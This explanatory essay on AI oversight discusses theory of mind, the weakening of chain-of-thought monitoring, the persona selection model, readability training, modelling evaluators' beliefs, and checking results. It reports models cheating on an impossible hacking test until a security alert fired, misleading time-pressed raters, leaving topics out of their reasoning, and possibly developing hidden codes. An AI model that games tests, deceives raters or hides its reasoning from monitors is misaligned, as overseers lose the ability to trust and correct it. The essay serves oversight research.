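Overseeing an AI doesn't require predicting everything it does. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), people who monitor a system need to notice mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Software can block many unauthorised actions by checking a list of permissions. But recognising a mistake or an unapproved strategy usually requires working out what the system was trying to do, which people do using theory of mind.

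### Where overseers rely on theory of mind

Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks) to speed up a slow billing program, and the agent rewrites a file that handles dates. A reviewer can't see how the file is connected to the program's speed. Like the onlooker who saw the woman turn round in the street, he looks for a goal that would explain the action.

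An unexplained step is useful evidence of dishonesty in a human engineer, because engineers mostly take routes that other engineers recognise. Suppose an honest engineer takes a step the reviewer can't explain on 1% of tasks, and a dishonest one does so on 20%. Such a step then multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 20. If an honest AI agent takes unexplained steps on 10% of tasks because it doesn't follow human routines, and a dishonest one still does so on 20%, the same step only doubles the odds. The reviewer will raise many false alarms, as the commentators did over move 37. If he gets used to them and starts ignoring unexplained steps, he will miss the few that do reflect dishonesty.

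Overseers also use theory of mind to choose what to test. Nobody can test every situation, so testers pick the ones that would confuse or tempt a person, and skip easy cases once a system has handled hard ones. A tester thinking this way would not have looked for KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, or checked whether GPT-5 adds 60-digit numbers better than 59-digit ones. Both weaknesses were regular enough to learn, but human intuition about where to look would have missed them. Testers can partly replace that intuition with programs that search for failures and with knowledge of how developers trained the system.

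Noticing that an agent is acting out of character depends less on sharing its way of thinking, because an overseer can compare its behavior with its own record, whatever heuristics it uses. This only works if the record is consistent. When a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, as Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks, a single odd action may be chance. The comparison also misses flaws that were there from the start, because they are part of the record.

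The last use is in reading a model's written reasoning, where readers fill the gaps with steps they would have taken themselves. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (which steps it took). Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding by the schoolbook method would mislead a reader about process, and the reader would have no reason to doubt it because a person would have added that way.

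### What written reasoning shows, and for how long

Written reasoning still helps overseers a great deal, because it is in human language and can show what a model intends before the model acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading this reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. That fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's estimates depend heavily on the reasoning it happens to write.

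Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in monitoring models' written reasoning but warned that this lets some misbehaviour through and may be fragile. One reason it may be fragile is that models write out their reasoning partly to make up for limited processing. A standard language model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so writing intermediate steps gives it more to work with. A model that can do more processing per token has less need to write out those steps, which leaves less reasoning to monitor.

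Evidence that this is happening appeared in late 2026. UK AISI has tracked several properties that make models easy to monitor, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, this test doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary use.

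A separate group measured how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate without written reasoning falls to 50%. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts this length at probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the change mostly to better prediction of text, along with some changes in how engineers build the networks. The study measures prediction by perplexity:

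perplexity = exp(average of −log P(next token))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity before any further training could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Developers can't easily avoid this side effect, since lowering perplexity is a basic aim of training. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

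Reinforcement learning might also change the language that models reason in. If developers reward only the final answer, nothing keeps the words before it to their ordinary meanings, and a model could develop a private code for the same reason the Hanabi programs did. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call such a language "neuralese" in *The Persona Selection Model* and are unsure whether to expect it.

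The evidence on how reinforcement learning affects monitoring is mixed. OpenAI's study found that it can increase a model's control over the content of its reasoning. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), reasoning becomes harder to monitor when the reward favors something other than what developers want. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes reasoning easier to monitor, without special effort, when the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer. These claims may be compatible, because rewarding right answers does little to encourage a model to write one thing and do another, while a badly chosen reward may encourage this.

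OpenAI's safety report on Astra says that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but that the company has seen no evidence of it reasoning in a hidden code. So the main problem in these findings is that written reasoning leaves things out, and readers can't recover what is missing by learning to decode the text.

Outside overseers may see even less. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed companies' products in May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and that some of Anthropic's models omitted the reasoning by default. Someone reading a summary sees only what the summarizing program kept.

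### Treating the model as a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that people can use ordinary psychology to predict the helpful Assistant that users talk to, because it is something like a person in a story. To predict the next words of a story, a language model has to represent what the characters want and believe. After learning from a huge amount of human writing, it can portray many characters, and further training picks out and refines one of them as the Assistant. This view, which they call the persona selection model, gives a reason to doubt, for language models, the assumption behind the worry about failed prediction, that a capable AI is a strange kind of mind. Anthropic adds that humanlike behaviour seems to be the default, and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

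The best evidence comes from training that spreads in unexpected ways. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The effect disappeared when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to bully if adults praise bullying, but learns to act if they praise him for playing a bully on stage. Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour and was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters.

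Some behaviour fits less well, such as models claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or giving bizarre answers to altered riddles. Marks and colleagues reply that a character can't know more than its author, so a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too. They therefore expect humanlike intentions but not always humanlike performance. If they are right, ordinary psychology will predict a model's intentions better than its mistakes.

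This reply makes the theory harder to refute, because humanlike behaviour counts as support and much of the rest can be attributed to limited ability. The theory does rule out text that serves a purpose other than portraying the character, and one experiment comes close to finding such text, since the Assistant's preferences affected words written as the user's. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it strongly dislikes. The model wrote the result that led to the pleasant task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the same model before its assistant training usually gave each result about half the time.

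Marks and colleagues also give reasons the theory could fail. Self-play programs became superhuman at Go without characters to imitate, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without them. More training after a language model has learned to predict text gives more opportunity for this. Tasks that no character in human writing could guide, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once, might also make a model less like the human characters it learned from. On the other hand, later models will be trained on a great deal of text about earlier AI assistants, which gives them a character to continue. Marks and colleagues noticed no decline in the theory's usefulness during 2025, when companies greatly expanded training beyond text prediction, but they think a decline is plausible.

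The experiments on bias show that a model can lose humanlike shortcuts and keep a humanlike character. ChatGPT no longer made most of the humanlike errors that GPT-3 made on puzzles, but it still talked like a helpful person. An overseer who sees a familiar character may wrongly expect familiar mistakes.

### Training models to write what people can follow

If a model's methods are hard to follow, developers can reward it for using clearer ones. In a prover–verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker model (the verifier) learns to judge whether they are correct. The prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. Developers also train the verifier on convincing wrong solutions, so that it doesn't accept solutions just because they sound good. They hope that if a weak model can check an argument, a person can too.

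The prover loses accuracy because it has to give up correct solutions that the verifier can't follow. Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how well people check the solutions. The figures below are invented.

| | Hard-to-follow method | Readable method |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5% | 8% |
| Share of wrong answers the reader catches | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that get through | 4% | 1.6% |

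Although the readable model makes more mistakes, it does less damage when readers catch them. If nobody reads its solutions, or readers accept whatever looks plausible, the less readable model is better. Choosing the readable model will also reduce accuracy most where inhuman methods have the biggest advantage, as with the chess sacrifice that a grandmaster ruled out because of otherwise sound habits.

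Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that needs no verifier. They reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output, a quantity called mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty left after reading the reasoning

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, which is one bit of uncertainty. If its reasoning lets a reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information, compared with zero for reasoning unrelated to the answer.

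Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models that researchers had deliberately altered to make their reasoning less informative, and the reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. With ordinary models, the method improved predictions of unsafe answers. It also avoids the known risk that a model rewarded for satisfying a monitor will learn to please the monitor instead of behaving well.

But text can be informative without being readable. A private code like the ones in Hanabi could earn the maximum reward under this formula if the reader used to calculate the reward could decode it. The monitors in these experiments got better at their job, so that doesn't seem to have happened. A natural safeguard would be to keep the training close to human language, much as the Diplodocus programs stayed close to human play in Diplomacy.

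### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' behaviour, and those ratings can be wrong when raters misunderstand what happened. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

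Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit the rating to what the evaluator thought she saw. They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball:

true value = sum over features of (how far the feature is present × how much she likes it)

rating = sum over features of (how far she believes it is present × how much she likes it)

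How much she likes each feature is the same in both formulas, so developers who know her beliefs can work it out from her ratings and then calculate the true value.

A simple example has two features, a hand grasping a ball and a hand hovering in front of it. A person watches two videos in which the hand only hovers, one filmed from the front and one from an angle that shows the gap between hand and ball a little better.

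| Video | Her belief that it grasps | Her belief that it hovers | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the front | 80% | 20% | 0.8 |
| From an angle | 30% | 70% | 0.3 |

Taken at face value, both ratings count as approval of hovering. But if *g* is how much she likes grasping and *h* is how much she likes hovering, the table gives 0.8*g* + 0.2*h* = 0.8 and 0.3*g* + 0.7*h* = 0.3. The only solution is *g* = 1 and *h* = 0. The ratings therefore show that she likes grasping and places no value on hovering, even though she never saw a grasp and was wrong or unsure about both videos.

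With only the front view, there would be one equation and two unknowns, so we couldn't tell what she wants. Lang and Forré prove more generally that ratings are enough to recover the true values if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough between observations that the features of anything the agent could do match some combination of those beliefs.

This proposal is a promising reply to the claim that oversight must fail once people misread an AI, because it treats the misreading as something developers can correct. But developers have to know what the evaluator believes, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody even has a list of the features people care about. They show that a broader model of the evaluator's beliefs can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the exact model allows. They suggest building it from a large AI model's internal concepts,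 which works only if each human concept can be reproduced by a weighted sum of those concepts. McGrath and colleagues found many such sums inside AlphaZero, though some concepts became harder to recover as it grew stronger. The proposal is still theoretical and has not been tested on real evaluators.

### Programs that learn to predict agents

If people's intuitions about machines are wrong, a program might learn to predict them better. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict what agents would do in small grid mazes, without building in any assumption that the agents were rational or had goals. One part of the network summarises how an agent behaved in earlier mazes, another tracks what it has done so far in the current one, and a third combines the two into a prediction.

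In the most realistic test, the network learned from 120 trained agents and then predicted the behavior of 120 new ones. Some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The network worked out each new agent's type from its behavior in a few past mazes. It also sorted the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, those that followed walls on the left and those that followed walls on the right. An overseer would want this sort of discovery because it describes a machine's habit in terms a person can understand.

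What the network had learned depended on which agents it had watched. In a simpler test, each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. After seeing an agent move left once, an ideal observer used to agents that nearly always repeat themselves would raise the probability of another left move from 20% to about 96%. An ideal observer used to erratic agents would raise it to only 25%. Networks that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained on one kind of agent came close to these ideal judgments for that kind and did worse with others. A new AI system may differ from its predecessors in a way that makes experience with them misleading, and the people relying on the network might not know. Training on a mixture of agents helped, just as considering more possibilities helped the observer who allowed for an agent that might look ahead.

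Language models are much harder to predict than agents in a grid. The assessors in PredictaBoard mostly failed to predict a model's mistakes. Companies have adopted a less ambitious version of the idea. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one leading AI model now typically reviews another's actions and reasoning. This saves people most of the reading, but they have to trust the reviewer, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

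### Checking results instead of predicting actions

If a person or a program can reliably check a result, as with a solved Rubik's cube, an overseer can ignore how the AI reached it, even if it took inhuman shortcuts. Many important tasks can be checked this way. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that reasoning models have improved most where answers are easy to verify, so some of the most capable behaviour is also the easiest to check.

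An imperfect check becomes less trustworthy as tasks get harder, however. Suppose a test accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones.

| Share of attempts that are right | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0% | 100% |

The last row describes a real case. UK AISI accidentally made a test of hacking skill impossible to solve by misconfiguring it, so any pass would have been false. The model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert. The institute treats its count of detected cheating attempts as a minimum, because its monitor may have missed some.

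The table is based on the assumption that wrong answers pass by luck. Training that rewards a model for passing can raise the 2%, because the model learns what the test accepts. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which language models trained on human ratings led people under time pressure to overrate the models' answers and programs. A check on the result can also miss side effects, such as the damage the air conditioners did to the ozone layer, and it may come too late, after the agent has sent the money or deleted the records.

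### Oversight that never relied on predicting actions

Some people would say that humans can oversee an AI without predicting everything it does. A hospital oversees a surgeon by checking her training, limiting which operations she may perform, keeping records and comparing her patients' results with other surgeons'. It doesn't need to predict each movement of her hands. Regulators approve drugs without knowing how each patient will respond. Auditing, monitoring and investigation, as UK AISI describes them, work in a similar way. Blocking an agent's access to the payment system prevents it from misusing that system, whatever its reasons. Mills (2026) also writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor.

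This is true of a large part of oversight, and it is the best reason not to conclude that people can't control an AI just because they can't predict its next action. But human institutions rely on theory of mind more than they seem to. For example, an accountant who examines the entries made just before bonuses are due is guessing how a person would cheat.

Being able to guess where an agent will go wrong saves a reviewer a lot of work. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer has time to check 100. If he picks at random, he has about a 10% chance of finding at least one harmful action. If he can identify 500 risky actions that include eight of the ten, and picks his 100 from those, the chance is about 83%. When the agent goes wrong in places no person would suspect, his chance falls back to about 10%.

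A reviewer who can't predict where a model will go wrong could check everything instead. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computation. If a model takes 10,000 actions, a machine can read them all, so no one has to guess where to look, but someone still has to define what counts as harmful.
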